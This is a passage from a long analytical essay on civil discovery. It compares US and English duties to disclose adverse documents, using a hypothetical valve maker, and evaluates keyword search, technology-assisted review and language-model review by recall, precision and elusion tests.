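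Those figures count only missing responses. If the valve maker had listed the 600 documents and left out the 20, its response would have counted as compliant in a docket study, and it might have looked complete to the attorney who received it. That attorney would then have answered the survey on the basis of 600 documents that were easy to request, and would have joined the majority who thought the pilot brought out nothing new.

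Hindsight could push the answers in the same direction. Attorneys have to imagine what they would have requested if they had never seen the response. Someone who has just read a memo about cracks in a prototype may feel sure they would have requested "all design records" anyway. Pride may also discourage attorneys from agreeing with the item, since agreeing means admitting that their own requests would have missed something.

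The 24 percent figure is also not negligible, because if the attorneys were right, the pilot produced information in a substantial minority of Arizona cases that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The survey does not show how much that information mattered. It could have included anything from a duplicate invoice to a memo that decided the case.

I would give the first explanation the most weight in ordinary disputes, where neither side has much to hide. But a duty to volunteer adverse documents is meant for cases where a party does have something to hide, and the survey is weakest there. A better test would be to search a sample of parties' files independently after they responded, and count the relevant documents they had left out. Ordinary discovery offers an easier test. If a later document request turned up an adverse report that the party had failed to list under oath, researchers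 could count that as a breach, though they would still miss documents that neither the sworn response nor the later request revealed.

### Arizona's and Utah's state courts

Arizona's lawyers were already familiar with this kind of duty, because the state's own courts have required broad disclosure since 1992. Under the state's Rule 26.1, parties must disclose the documents they know of and believe may be relevant, including harmful ones. A separate provision in its Rule 37 lets judges go as far as dismissing a claim or defense when a party or attorney knowingly fails to disclose damaging or unfavorable information. This penalty addresses the objection that excluding a hidden document does not hurt the party hiding it, but the opponent must still discover the omission and show that the party knew.

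The state rule may help explain why more parties complied in Arizona than in Illinois during the federal pilot. It also makes it harder to generalize from Arizona, since a district whose lawyers had never worked under such a duty might have compliance closer to that in Illinois.

Utah overhauled discovery in its state courts in November 2011. Parties there must disclose the documents they may offer in their own case, and any they mention in their pleadings, without waiting for a request. The state also limited discovery according to the size of the claim. A plaintiff who seeks $50,000 or less gets five document requests, no interrogatories and three hours of depositions, while one who seeks $300,000 or more gets 20 document requests, 20 interrogatories and 30 hours of depositions.

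The National Center for State Courts, a research organization that serves state judges, evaluated the reform in 2015 and found that cases closed sooner and settled more often than before. These results don't show how a duty to volunteer adverse documents would work, because the valve maker could leave out its failed tests in Utah too, though reformers often cite the state in favor of early disclosure. The evaluation also cannot separate the effect of disclosure from that of the limits, because both took effect together. Under those limits, an omission could do more harm than in federal court, since a plaintiff with five document requests has fewer chances to ask for what the company left out.

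### Federal rulemaking since the pilot

Lee and Cantone's report on the pilot was on the agenda of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules in March 2023, and the committee listed as one of its projects considering whether the "thorough report" pointed toward "some targeted rule amendments". The agenda for that fall's meeting put the report before the discovery subcommittee and included notes from the subcommittee's August meeting. The discovery amendments that took effect in December 2025 cover how parties plan for privilege claims, and the disclosure duty in Rule 26(a)(1) is still the narrow one adopted in 2000.

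## The English duty to disclose adverse documents

English courts have long required parties to list the documents that damage their own case, even if the opponent has not identified them. The rules on how hard parties must search have changed several times.

The Court of Appeal set the widest version of the duty in 1882, in *Compagnie Financière du Pacifique v Peruvian Guano Co*, a dispute over an alleged agreement in the guano trade. The defendants had seen the plaintiffs' minute book and wanted the documents referred to in it. Lord Justice Brett held that a party must list any document that might, directly or indirectly, help the other side advance its own case or damage the listing party's. This included any document that might fairly lead the other side to "a train of inquiry" that could do either. Under this test the valve maker would have to list its cracked-valve reports and also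 its testing department's staff rota, because the other side could use the rota to find out whom to ask.

This broad test left parties little excuse for omitting documents, but it became very expensive to apply once companies had photocopiers and email. Lord Woolf, the judge who reviewed English civil justice in the 1990s, recommended a narrower duty, which took effect in April 1999 as Part 31 of the Civil Procedure Rules. Under Part 31's "standard disclosure", a party must list the documents it relies on, those that adversely affect its own or another party's case, and those that support another party's case. It must also make a reasonable search for documents in the last two groups. The valve maker would no longer have to list its staff rota, but it would still have to search for the cracked-valve reports and list them.

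Large companies still found this too costly. According to Mondaq's *English Disclosure At A Crossroads*, complaints from clients, especially GC100, a group of senior lawyers at Britain's largest listed companies, led to a pilot scheme for the Business and Property Courts. These specialist courts hear commercial disputes in London and seven other cities. The pilot began in January 2019, and a nearly identical permanent regime, Practice Direction 57AD, replaced it in October 2022. On October 1, 2026, a reorganization put these courts into a single division of the High Court. As Enyo Law's *Goodbye Chancery, Hello Business And Property Division* (2026) explains, this changed almost nothing for the people who use them.

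Part 31 still governs claims in most other English courts, including one by a worker injured by the bursting valve. So in the English version of the valve case, the *claimant* (the English term for plaintiff) is a factory owner who lost production.

### From the threat of a lawsuit to the signed certificate

Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 57AD*, the duty to preserve documents begins before anyone sues, as it does in America. Once the valve maker knows that it may become a party to a lawsuit, it must suspend routine deletion and send a litigation hold to current and former employees who may have documents that the company lacks. Its solicitors, the lawyers who run the case, must explain the duty and get written confirmation that the company has taken these steps. When the company serves its defense, it must confirm to the claimant that it has preserved the documents.

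With its opening statement of its case, each side must give Initial Disclosure, which consists of the key documents it has relied on and the key documents the other side needs to understand the case against it. Initial Disclosure does not cover adverse documents and requires no new search, so the valve maker can leave out all 20 damaging documents at this stage. The parties can agree to skip Initial Disclosure, and no party has to give it if one of them states in good faith that it would involve more than about 1,000 pages or 200 documents, whichever is larger.

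Anything further is Extended Disclosure. An American plaintiff can start a search by serving a request, but in these courts a judge must first approve the search. The parties prepare for that decision by filling in a joint form, the Disclosure Review Document. Within 28 days of the last statement of case, each party says whether it is likely to want a search. If either is, the claimant has until 42 days after that statement to draft a list of "Issues for Disclosure", the key disputed questions that the court will need documents to settle, and to propose a kind of disclosure for each. The other side has 21 days to respond. Both sides then set out where their data is, how they would search it and what that would cost. They file the form at least five days before the case management conference, the hearing at which the judge plans the case.

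The judge chooses among five "models", and can apply different ones to different issues:

| Model | What the party must disclose | New search |
|---|---|---|
| A | Known adverse documents only | None |
| B | Key documents, as in Initial Disclosure but without the page limit | None |
| C | Particular documents, or narrow classes of them, that the other side or the judge has described | For those documents |
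| D | Documents likely to support or harm either side's case on the issue | Reasonable and proportionate |
| E | The same, plus documents that may lead to a train of inquiry | Usually broader, and only in exceptional cases |

The *Peruvian Guano* test remains available as Model E. Model C is the closest to an American document request, although a party should not ask for "any or all documents relating to" a subject. A party has no automatic right to a search and must show that the one it wants is reasonable and proportionate, based on factors such as the complexity of the case, the expense, and the likelihood that useful documents exist.

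The duty to disclose known adverse documents applies under all five models, and even when the judge orders no Extended Disclosure. In that case, the valve maker must hand over the documents within 60 days of the first case management conference. The duty covers known documents that hurt the company on any disputed issue, including issues the parties left off their list of Issues for Disclosure. It lasts until the end of any appeal.

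Finally, the company serves a Disclosure Certificate, with a signed statement of truth that it has disclosed all known adverse documents. The certificate must name the person who signed it and explain why that person is suitable. If a document no longer exists, the company must describe it and explain when and how it disappeared.

### What a company "knows"

A *known adverse document* is one that a party is "actually aware" of without searching further than it already has. The party must be aware both that the document is or was in its control and that it is adverse. Adverse documents that a company found in searches before the lawsuit therefore count.

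A company is aware of an adverse document if anyone there with accountability or responsibility for the events in the case, or for running the lawsuit, is aware of it. The company must also take reasonable steps to check with people who had such responsibility and have since left. At the valve maker, the people whose awareness counts clearly include the head of testing and the in-house lawyer handling the claim, but probably not a sales assistant who happens to have a copy of a test report.

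These definitions left it unclear whether a company had to do anything to find out what its people knew. If the rules require no search, perhaps it could wait for someone to mention a document. Mr Justice Stuart-Smith addressed this question under the pilot in *Castle Water v Thames Water* (2020). *The disclosure pilot and adverse documents* (Fennell, 2020) describes the case as a very large claim with potentially huge numbers of documents, most of them electronic.

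The judge held that a company must take reasonable and proportionate steps to check whether it has known adverse documents, and then to locate them. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, he reasoned partly from the rule about people who have left, since it would be odd if a company had to ask its former engineers about damaging documents but not its current ones. The Law Gazette reports that he called the opposite view a "rogue's charter". He also used counsel's example of a party that knows it has an adverse document but claims not to have located it because it might be in either of two drawers.

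McCabe, writing for the law firm Stewarts, explains that in a complex case or a large organization, a company must ask people at every level who would be aware of adverse documents. It can ask only its leaders if nobody more junior is likely to know anything relevant. Fennell adds that one generalized question is not enough. The valve maker should therefore ask the technicians who ran the pressure tests, as well as the director of engineering, specifically about those tests.

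If the company makes these checks properly once the case has started and the two sides have settled what they are arguing about, it has to repeat them only when something material changes, such as the claimant amending its claim to include a second valve design. If somebody comes across an adverse document in the meantime, the company must still disclose it.

Stuart-Smith saw "a clear distinction" between checks and searches, but Fennell, a barrister, doubts this. Asking an engineer whether she remembers any failed tests is plainly a check, and searching every mailbox for the word "crack" is plainly a search. An engineer who looks through her own test folder to refresh her memory is doing something in between. Lawyers have already blurred the two words. Ashby's *Continuing Obligation To Disclose Adverse Documents*, for example, summarizes the judgment as requiring reasonable and proportionate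 "searches" for known adverse documents.

Suppose the head of testing remembers six of the 20 damaging documents, and an engineer who left last year remembers another five. The other nine are automated test logs and old emails that nobody has thought about for years. Proper checks should bring out the first 11, but the other nine will probably stay hidden unless the judge orders a search. A search with a recall of 70 percent would find about six of them.

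### The reward for not looking

The duty takes little work because the valve maker may only need to question a dozen people, while a full search would mean going through 100,000 documents. But the company has considerable control over what its people know.

Suppose that, before any judge has ordered a search, the valve maker's managing director is deciding whether to have somebody read the old test logs. The logs might help the defense by showing that the claimant's valve passed, but suppose there is an even chance that they contain the damaging results, which on the earlier figures would add $3 million to what the company expects to pay. Reading them then costs the company $1.5 million on average, plus the cost of the work. If nobody reads them, the director can honestly sign the certificate. Under Part 31 the temptation to leave the logs unread is weaker, because the company has to make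 a reasonable search anyway.

Two companies with identical files can therefore end up with different obligations. A valve maker that investigated the burst thoroughly and read every log has to disclose the bad ones, while one that never investigated has much less to disclose. A report that a company's lawyers commissioned for the lawsuit may be privileged, but the original logs are not. In Dye's model, luck determines whether a manager has any bad news to withhold, but an English company can reduce its chance of having bad news to disclose by leaving its files unread.

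*Castle Water* rules out the crudest forms of deliberate ignorance, such as not asking a technician a question because the company suspects the answer. A company preparing for trial also has its own reasons to read its files, because the other side may cross-examine its engineers about them. If the judge orders Model D, the company must search for documents on the issues the order covers. That leaves a gap in cases, or on issues, where the company does not search. The American pilot of 2017 to 2020 addressed this gap by requiring the signer to swear to a reasonable inquiry, which meant more work in every case.

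### Who checks the company's answer

The company's solicitors are the first safeguard. They owe duties to the court to help the client comply, to act honestly, and to review any claim that a document is privileged. Fennell thinks their role in finding known adverse documents is weaker than it was under Part 31. Under that Part, he writes, the best course is for the solicitor to take possession of the original documents early and decide what is relevant, because the client should not make that decision. A solicitor with reasonable grounds to suspect that the client is holding something back must investigate. A solicitor who learns that disclosure was incomplete must get the client's permission to correct it, and withdraw from the case if the client refuses.

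Fennell understands checks as steps that the client can take without a solicitor's supervision, so the solicitor may see only what the company's staff chose to mention. He advises solicitors to record what they told the client and what the client agreed to do, so that they can later give evidence about the checks. Such a record would help a court distinguish a company that asked 15 named engineers about failed tests from one that sent a single vague email to the board.

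If the claimant suspects a gap in the other side's disclosure, it can ask the judge for further orders. If a party has not, or may not have, complied adequately with an order for Extended Disclosure, the judge can require a revised certificate, wider searches, or a witness statement explaining what the party did. The judge can also order disclosure of specific documents that the original order did not cover, if this is necessary to decide the case justly. Either way, the claimant must show that its request is reasonable and proportionate, and will normally need evidence to support it.

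That evidence is hard to get because English procedure has no routine equivalent of the American deposition, so the claimant's lawyer usually first questions the valve maker's engineers at trial. A party can, however, request any document that the other side mentions in a witness statement or an expert's report. An expert who cites the fourth series of pressure tests therefore gives the claimant a reason to ask about the first three.

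If a party breaches its duties, the judge can adjourn a hearing, order the party to pay costs, or put conditions on its further disclosure, as well as use the court's ordinary sanctions. Individuals face the most severe threat. Anyone who signs a false Disclosure Certificate without an honest belief in its truth, or causes somebody else to sign one, may face contempt proceedings, which can end in prison. This probably deters a director who has read the cracked-valve reports from certifying that there are none. It is a much weaker deterrent to a director who makes half-hearted checks, hears nothing and signs in good faith, because that director has an honest belief to rely on, even though the company has breached the duty as Stuart-Smith explained it.

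### The survey of 2025–26

The regime was meant to save costs, make disclosure more accurate, reduce the burden on courts and get the parties to cooperate. The Disclosure Review Working Group's *Review of Disclosure in the Business and Property Courts* (2026), published in July, summarizes a survey on whether the regime had achieved these aims. The group received 215 responses between November 17, 2025 and February 4, 2026, from solicitors, barristers, judges and companies that process documents for lawsuits. Most respondents worked on London litigation.

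Of all respondents, 19 percent agreed that the reforms had been a success, and 64 percent disagreed. Barristers were the most negative, with 77 percent disagreeing. Of all respondents, 47 percent thought parties now fought more disclosure disputes in court than under Part 31, and 9 percent thought they fought fewer.

Of the respondents, 67 percent said that disclosure now took a larger share of a case's total costs, and hardly anyone said it took a smaller one. Of those who reported a rise, half put it between 10 and 25 percent, and 36 percent put it higher. They most often blamed the procedural work, including the Disclosure Review Document. Parties pay for this work before anyone has reviewed a document. *Henshaw J Talk to Leeds Business & Property Courts Forum* (Henshaw, 2026), a High Court judge's unofficial account of the responses, mentions examples in which the list of issues alone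 took a senior solicitor 25 to 40 hours.

Respondents also supplied figures from recent cases. In 20 examples, the cost per disclosed document ranged from £4 to £333. At those rates, disclosing 600 documents would cost the valve maker between £2,400 and about £200,000. The measure is crude, because a party whose careful search yields 30 important documents will have a higher cost per document than one that hands over thousands of marginal ones.

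People chose whether to answer the survey, and Henshaw warned that those with strong, often negative, views may be overrepresented. The 64 percent is therefore a poor estimate of what all users of these courts think. The working group also acknowledged that data volumes and technology have changed too much for a clean cost comparison with Part 31. The written comments can be read in different ways. Henshaw, who condensed them with the help of AI, reported that many respondents found the preservation duties too onerous, but the working group later reported that respondents generally did not.

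The survey is more useful for learning where the procedure goes wrong. Many respondents in different jobs complained about the same form and described how it raised costs. Henshaw also relays a complaint that parties define the issues narrowly to block disclosure of potentially adverse documents. This tactic should not work for documents a company knows about, because the duty covers every disputed issue. It could work well for the nine documents that nobody remembers, because a search follows the list of issues.

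Respondents wanted to keep the duty to disclose known adverse documents and generally regarded it as an important safeguard. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Disclosure Review Working Group considering simplification of Practice Direction 57AD* reports that a majority thought it a helpful reform. If the sample leans negative, its praise deserves some extra weight. But, as in the American surveys, lawyers could judge only what they had seen, so their approval is weak evidence of how many adverse documents the duty brings out. In the survey, 44 percent could not say whether the same exercise under Part 31 would have produced more or fewer documents. Respondents also reported that judges hardly ever order Model A, so few respondents can have seen the duty operate as the only form of disclosure on an issue.

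Forty percent of respondents favored going back to Part 31 and 48 percent opposed it. The working group will not recommend a simple return to it, but aims to propose a simpler version of the current regime and hopes to consult on its recommendations in late 2026 or early 2027. According to Henshaw, respondents generally supported cutting the five models to B and D and keeping the known-adverse duty as a separate obligation. In the valve case, the company would then have to search for the old test logs under Model D, but under Model B it would disclose them only if somebody remembered them.

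## Finding documents only the other side has seen

An English company has to question its own staff about damaging documents before the claimant requests any, but in an American federal court the plaintiff has to request them by describing documents she has never seen. The valve maker then runs the search, though it expects to pay $3 million more if the 20 damaging documents come out. Even without sabotage, every search of 100,000 documents misses some relevant ones, and the company has little reason to look again for those that would cost it money.

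### Describing documents without seeing them

For more than four decades, Rule 34 has required requests to describe documents with "reasonable particularity," as a commentary on the legal publishing site JD Supra points out. In practice, someone at the company should be able to tell from the request which documents it covers. Even a request that meets this standard, such as one for reports, data and emails about pressure tests since 2015, can miss relevant documents. If the engineers developed the valve under a project name, a literal-minded reviewer may leave out every test filed under that name, and the plaintiff won't know the name exists.

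Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore ask broadly, and defendants answer with broad objections. The Sedona Conference is a research group whose guidelines on digital evidence influence many judges. Its *Primer on Crafting eDiscovery Requests with "Reasonable Particularity"* (2021) describes years of complaints that boilerplate made it hard to tell what parties were requesting or producing. The valve maker could once object that a request was vague, overbroad and burdensome, and then hand over 600 documents "subject to" those objections. The plaintiff could not tell whether it had withheld other documents because of them.

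Amendments in December 2015 were meant to fix this. They added the present duties to object specifically and to say whether any documents are being withheld because of an objection. A party must also say when it will produce the documents, and if it objects to only part of a request, it must allow inspection of the rest. According to the law firm Troutman (2017), a party may be able to meet the duty to disclose withholding by describing the search it made. The valve maker could answer, for example, that it searched four engineers' mailboxes for 2019 through 2022. That helps the plaintiff, who would then know that the search left out 2018 and the head of testing's mailbox.

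The duty covers only documents that the company holds back because of an objection. If the company takes "pressure tests" to mean only the formal tests for the safety certificate, and doesn't object, it can report that it is withholding nothing. The duty also doesn't cover documents that the company's search never found.

### Working out what to ask for

A plaintiff's lawyer often does better to ask about the company's record systems before requesting documents. The lawyer can ask where the engineers saved test results, who could edit them and how long the company kept its chats. The answer about chats can decide a case, since a company may have set them to delete automatically, as Google did. If the testing department kept a database with one row for each test, the plaintiff can request the whole table instead of guessing the titles of reports.

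Rule 30(b)(6) lets her put such questions to the company itself. She names the company as the witness and lists the subjects she wants to cover. The company must choose one or more people to speak for it and prepare them to testify to what it knows or can reasonably find out. An engineer in an ordinary deposition can truthfully say that another department handled the failed valves, but a Rule 30(b)(6) witness has to find out what that department did. The company still picks and prepares the witness, and the subjects she lists must also be described with reasonable particularity, so the rule works best once she has some idea of how the company is organized.

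Outsiders may have copies of the company's documents. The contract laboratory may have kept its emails with the valve maker as well as the test results. Leaks can also reveal documents. In 1994, reporters and Congress received papers that a paralegal had copied while working on the files of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. The papers included a 1963 memo in which a lawyer called nicotine addictive. After that, people suing cigarette makers knew what kind of research to ask for.

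The documents a company produces also contain clues to missing ones. An email may refer to an attachment that was not produced, or the company may produce test reports 13, 14 and 16 but not 15. In the 2023 patent case *LKQ v. Kia*, Kia could not locate documents from eight of the inventors of the disputed patents. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the judge ordered both sides to describe whose files they had searched and how. Links are a newer clue. In *Hubbard v. Crow*, described in National Law Review's *Rethinking Discovery Obligations for Modern Digital Files* (2025), a podcast recording that one side wanted existed only as a link in an email, and the link later stopped working. The podcaster held the file, but the judge gave weight to the plaintiff's lawyer having been able to get the recording edited, which suggested that the plaintiff had some control over it.

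A requester who notices a gap has to act on it. eDiscovery Today's *Provide the Requested Hit Report* (2026) describes a 2026 dispute over a sculpture allegedly worth $78 million, in which one side asked the judge to order a search of two more people's phones. The judge declined, largely because that side had said nothing about those phones for five months.

These methods probably suffice for subjects that any competent lawyer would think of. Most attorneys in the federal pilot of 2017 to 2020 thought they would have requested everything that compulsory disclosure brought out. The methods work less well for something the plaintiff has never heard of, like the valve maker's second design, unless a name or number in the documents produced happens to lead to it.

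### How the company looks

The company's lawyers first choose *custodians*, the people whose files they will search. Leaving someone off the list excludes all of that person's mail, so the two sides often fight over whether to include senior staff. In January 2026, according to Westlaw (2026), shareholders suing Disney over its streaming service asked a judge to reconsider a ruling that had left three senior employees off the list.

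The lawyers then usually filter the files with keywords. Each side can test a proposed list with a *hit report*, which shows how many documents each term finds. A search for "crack" and "fail" will find some of the valve maker's damaging documents, but it can miss others because inspectors of metal parts often call an apparent crack a "linear indication". It will also return irrelevant documents that use "crack" in another sense.

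David Blair and M. E. Maron measured this problem in 1985, in a study of about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit over an accident. Lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had at least 75 percent of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then sampled the documents the searches had missed, had the lawyers judge them, and estimated that the searches had found about 20 percent of the relevant documents on average. Part of the reason was that people who criticized the event called it an accident, while those who might be to blame tended to write about a "situation" or a "difficulty". The results come from one case and a search system of the early 1980s, but the finding about euphemism matters especially for adverse documents, because the people who write them have the most reason to choose mild words.

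*Technology-assisted review* relies less on guessing search terms. Lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns which features distinguish the two groups and ranks the rest by likely relevance. In the version called continuous active learning, reviewers read the highest-ranked documents first, the software learns from each decision, and the team stops when new relevant documents become rare.

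*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) is the best-known evidence for using software to choose which documents people read. It used results from a government-run contest on a collection of 569,034 emails. For most topics, about 1 percent or less of the emails were relevant. On average, teams that used software this way found 77 percent of the relevant emails, and 85 percent of the emails they selected were relevant. Teams that read everything found 59 percent, and 32 percent of the emails they selected were relevant. In 2012 a federal magistrate judge, Andrew Peck, wrote the first opinion approving such a method, and lawyers now use it routinely.

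Review by language models requires no labeled examples. A senior lawyer writes instructions describing what counts as relevant, much like the written protocol that human reviewers receive, and the model applies them to each document and generates an explanation for each decision. *Beyond the Bar*, an early study of this method, tested it with GPT-4 on a live legal matter. Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026) includes an article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues that describes the usual steps. The lawyers try the instructions on a small, varied sample, revise them where the model makes mistakes, and test the final version on a random sample before applying it to the whole collection. Some of the article's contributors work for Relativity, which sells a leading tool of this kind.

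### Measuring what the search missed

Besides its recall, a search has a *precision*, the share of the documents it selects that are in fact relevant. Suppose that the valve maker's review has 75 percent recall and 50 percent precision, and that the company produces everything the review selects:

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 750 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Discarded | 250 | 98,250 | 98,500 |
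| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The company can check precision easily, because it only has to read what it selected. Recall is harder to check, because it also depends on the 250 relevant documents left in the discarded pile. The usual method is an *elusion test*, in which reviewers read a random sample of that pile. The share of the sample that is relevant estimates the *elusion rate*, which is the share of the whole pile that is relevant. Here the true rate is 250 out of 98,500, or about 0.25 percent, so a sample of 1,500 should contain about four relevant documents.

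Company lawyers can make this result sound better than it is by saying that more than 99.7 percent of what they discarded was irrelevant. Relevant documents are so rare in these files that 99 percent of the pile would have been irrelevant even if the company had discarded everything without searching.

The sample is also small for estimating recall. Four relevant documents out of 1,500 suggest that the company missed about 263 in all, but with so few, the true figure could be anywhere from about 70 to about 670. The company found 750, so its recall could be between 53 and 91 percent. The Ahmadia article suggests that about 1,000 random documents are typically enough if relevant documents are common enough, but in the valve case they are too rare. A thousand documents drawn from all 100,000 would contain about ten relevant ones. If the search had caught eight of those, its true recall could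 still be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent.

A larger sample would narrow these ranges but would still reveal little about the 20 damaging documents. If the search missed five of them, the same 25 percent that it missed overall, each would have a 1.5 percent chance of landing in the sample of 1,500, and the chance that the sample contains any of them would be about 7 percent. Someone would have to read about 44,000 discarded documents to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A company can honestly pass an elusion test, with a respectable recall figure, without finding the documents that would decide the case, because the test counts a missing lunch invitation for the test team the same as a missing report on cracked valves.

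Damaging documents may be easier or harder for a search to find than other documents. A report headed "Valve fracture at 60 percent of rated pressure" is very easy to find, but an engineer's note that "the issue we discussed has come back" is very hard to find, especially with keywords. Language models should handle euphemism better than keyword searches do, but the published tests don't show this because they score all relevant documents together.

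### How well language models do

Redgrave LLP, a law firm that specializes in digital evidence, published the most closely examined test so far in June 2026. It used 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid makers' records. A document counted as relevant if it showed compliance with federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, a violation of them or reckless disregard of them. Merely discussing opioid sales was not enough. One lawyer wrote instructions for Relativity aiR, a language-model tool, while 24 reviewers went through the documents with the same vendor's active learning software. An expert who had seen neither set of results judged a random 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. Robert Keeling, who led the study, summarized it on the vendor's website in *Results Are In*, which also gives the elusion rates and hours.

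| | Language model | Reviewers with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, an analysis of the test, reports that the reviewers also checked their own work in the standard way, by sampling the documents their process had set aside, and concluded that they had found 100 percent of the relevant material. The expert's sample of the whole collection put the figure at 64 percent. The standard check did not cover documents that a reviewer had opened and wrongly marked irrelevant. An elusion test for the valve maker should therefore sample from all the documents the company is not producing, including those its own reviewers rejected.

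Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalyzed Redgrave's data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and dispute that the language model won. They argue that the two columns measure different things. Redgrave counted everything the language model selected, but counted the active learning software's choices only if the reviewers also approved them. If reviewers must approve both sets of choices, the software's recall is 64 percent and the language model's is 59.5 percent. If neither set needs approval, the software reaches 97 percent and the language model stays at 88 percent. The 97 percent is less impressive than it looks because the reviewers had by then gone through 34,409 of the 45,004 documents on the software's list, and no company would want to produce all of those.

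Cormack and Grossman also found that an older method of their own, trained on only 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, did about as well as the language model and ran in seconds on ordinary computers once the documents had been converted into numbers. They have an interest in the older methods because they developed them, but their calculations use Redgrave's data and support a narrower reading of its result. The language model did better than a process in which 24 people overruled the software and rejected a third of what the expert considered relevant, but it was not clearly better than the older method at spotting relevant documents. A company choosing between the language model and that process still has a strong reason to use the language model, especially since it took 18 hours and the other process took 1,123.

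*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, a 2025 paper on search engines rather than lawsuits, reaches a similar conclusion to the reanalysis. It argues that software trained on a particular topic judges relevance better than a language model given general instructions.

Keeling, Mangum and colleagues (2026) reported much higher precision in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*. They ran aiR on 1,600 documents from a client's earlier case and got 89 percent recall and 85 percent precision, measured by agreement with the human reviewers' decisions. Precision also depends on the mix of documents. In the Redgrave test, the language model wrongly selected about 17 percent of the irrelevant documents. If it did the same with the valve maker's 99,000, it would pick out about 17,000 irrelevant documents along with some 880 relevant ones.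 But ordinary invoices might be easier to sort than opioid marketing, and the 2011 results show that high precision is possible even when relevant documents are rare.

All these figures also depend on who decides what is relevant. The Redgrave expert and the reviewers agreed on 32 percent of the documents that either called relevant. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies in which professional reviewers agreed on 16 to 35 percent. One archivist who judged the same documents at different times agreed with himself on only 60 to 81 percent, depending on the category. The Redgrave expert later took a second look at 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant but the language model had selected. With the model's reasons in front of him, he changed his mind on ten. Cameron points out that without a second expert to judge, nobody can tell whether he was correcting mistakes or had merely been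 persuaded by the model's reasons.

### Narrow readings and oversized productions

A company that reads a request too narrowly can score well on all of these measures, because its own lawyers decide what counts as relevant in the sample. If they take "pressure tests" to mean certification tests, they will mark the record of an engineer's informal trial on a cracked prototype as irrelevant. They will then find almost no missed documents in the elusion test.

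When a party reads a request narrowly, gaps in the documents it produces usually reveal it. It may produce certificates but no emails arranging the tests, or final reports with no drafts and no raw data. The number of documents can also be a clue. In *Scherer v. FCA*, a 2021 case discussed in *Courts Reject Speculative Requests for Discovery on Discovery*, the plaintiffs wanted to know why search terms had found 4,829 documents and the defendant had produced 698. Loose search terms could explain the 86 percent drop, and so could reviewers with a narrow idea of relevance. To tell which explanation applies in its own case, the valve plaintiff would do better to ask the company in writing how it understood "pressure tests" than to argue about the totals.

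A company can also bury damaging documents by producing too much. If the valve maker hands over 50,000 documents, the 20 are one in every 2,500, and a lawyer reading 50 an hour would need 1,000 hours to read them all. Rule 34 offers some protection by requiring a party to produce documents either as it ordinarily keeps them or sorted to match the requests. The plaintiff can detect the problem by reading a few hundred documents at random, which will show low precision, and by counting duplicates and automatic notices. Language models have made this tactic less effective because she can run the same kind of review on what she receives as the company ran on its files.

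Large numbers of similar documents can also distort the company's own test results. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) recounts that the plaintiffs in *Epic v. Apple* said 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple produced were versions of a single automated email. They calculated that Apple could claim over 75 percent recall overall while finding only 57 percent of everything else. If the other 1.6 million documents were 57 percent of those that existed, there were about 2.8 million. Adding the emails brings the total to about 5 million, of which Apple would have found 3.8 million, or 76 percent. The paper recommends reporting recall separately for different kinds of document, which would expose the difference.

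### Whether the requester may inspect the search

A plaintiff who doubts the company's search can ask the judge to let her investigate it. Lawyers call this *discovery on discovery*, and American judges generally dislike it. Under the Sedona Conference's sixth principle, the party producing documents is best placed to choose how to search its own records. Boehning and Toal (2025), in *Discovery Deficiencies Lead to Search Term Disclosure*, call this the general rule and say courts usually allow an inquiry only with concrete evidence that something went wrong.

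Trusting the producing party has advantages. The valve maker knows where its engineers save things, pays for the search, and has a lawyer who must sign the response after a reasonable inquiry. Its search methods have no bearing on whether the valve was defective, and a dispute about them can last longer than the search. Judges also want to protect lawyers' private thinking. A lawyer's instructions to a language model may show which facts the lawyer thinks matter, and the Ahmadia article warns that companies may avoid useful tools if they fear having to reveal such instructions. Defense lawyers also complain that plaintiffs demand openness to run up costs.

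The weakness in this position is that the party choosing the search method benefits when it fails. Ordinary suppliers lose customers if they do sloppy work, but a company that searches sloppily for documents that hurt its case may save $3 million. The plaintiff also needs concrete evidence, which she can mostly get only by inspecting the search or by luck.

Sometimes a party is lucky enough to get the missing documents from third parties. In *Lively v. Wayfarer Studios* (2025), the actor Blake Lively alleged that the defendants had sexually harassed her and then tried to damage her reputation. Third parties produced emails and texts with the defendants' representatives that the defendants had not produced. Some contained obvious search phrases such as "HR complaint". The defendants had also failed to produce documents attached to their own complaint. Judge Lewis Liman concluded that a reasonably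 diligent search would have found the messages, and ordered the defendants to disclose their search terms. He denied their request for Lively's terms because they had shown no gaps in what she had produced.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accuse LinkedIn of monopolizing a market. The company told them that it would filter the files of 19 custodians with 25 search strings, then have aiR, a language model tool, decide which of the remaining documents were relevant, with people checking samples of its decisions. The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid the filtering and to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates (the share of rejected documents that are actually relevant), its error rate and the number of people checking. In July 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused. The plaintiffs had not argued that the search strings were too narrow, and the files of two custodians alone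 came to about 800 gigabytes. According to Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, she treated the language model like any other search tool.

Beeler gave two reasons for her decision on the figures. LinkedIn had already disclosed that it would use such technology, as an earlier order in the case required. And the plaintiffs had identified only one deficiency, that just 204,444 documents had survived the filter, which she did not consider specific enough. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her reasons at more length.

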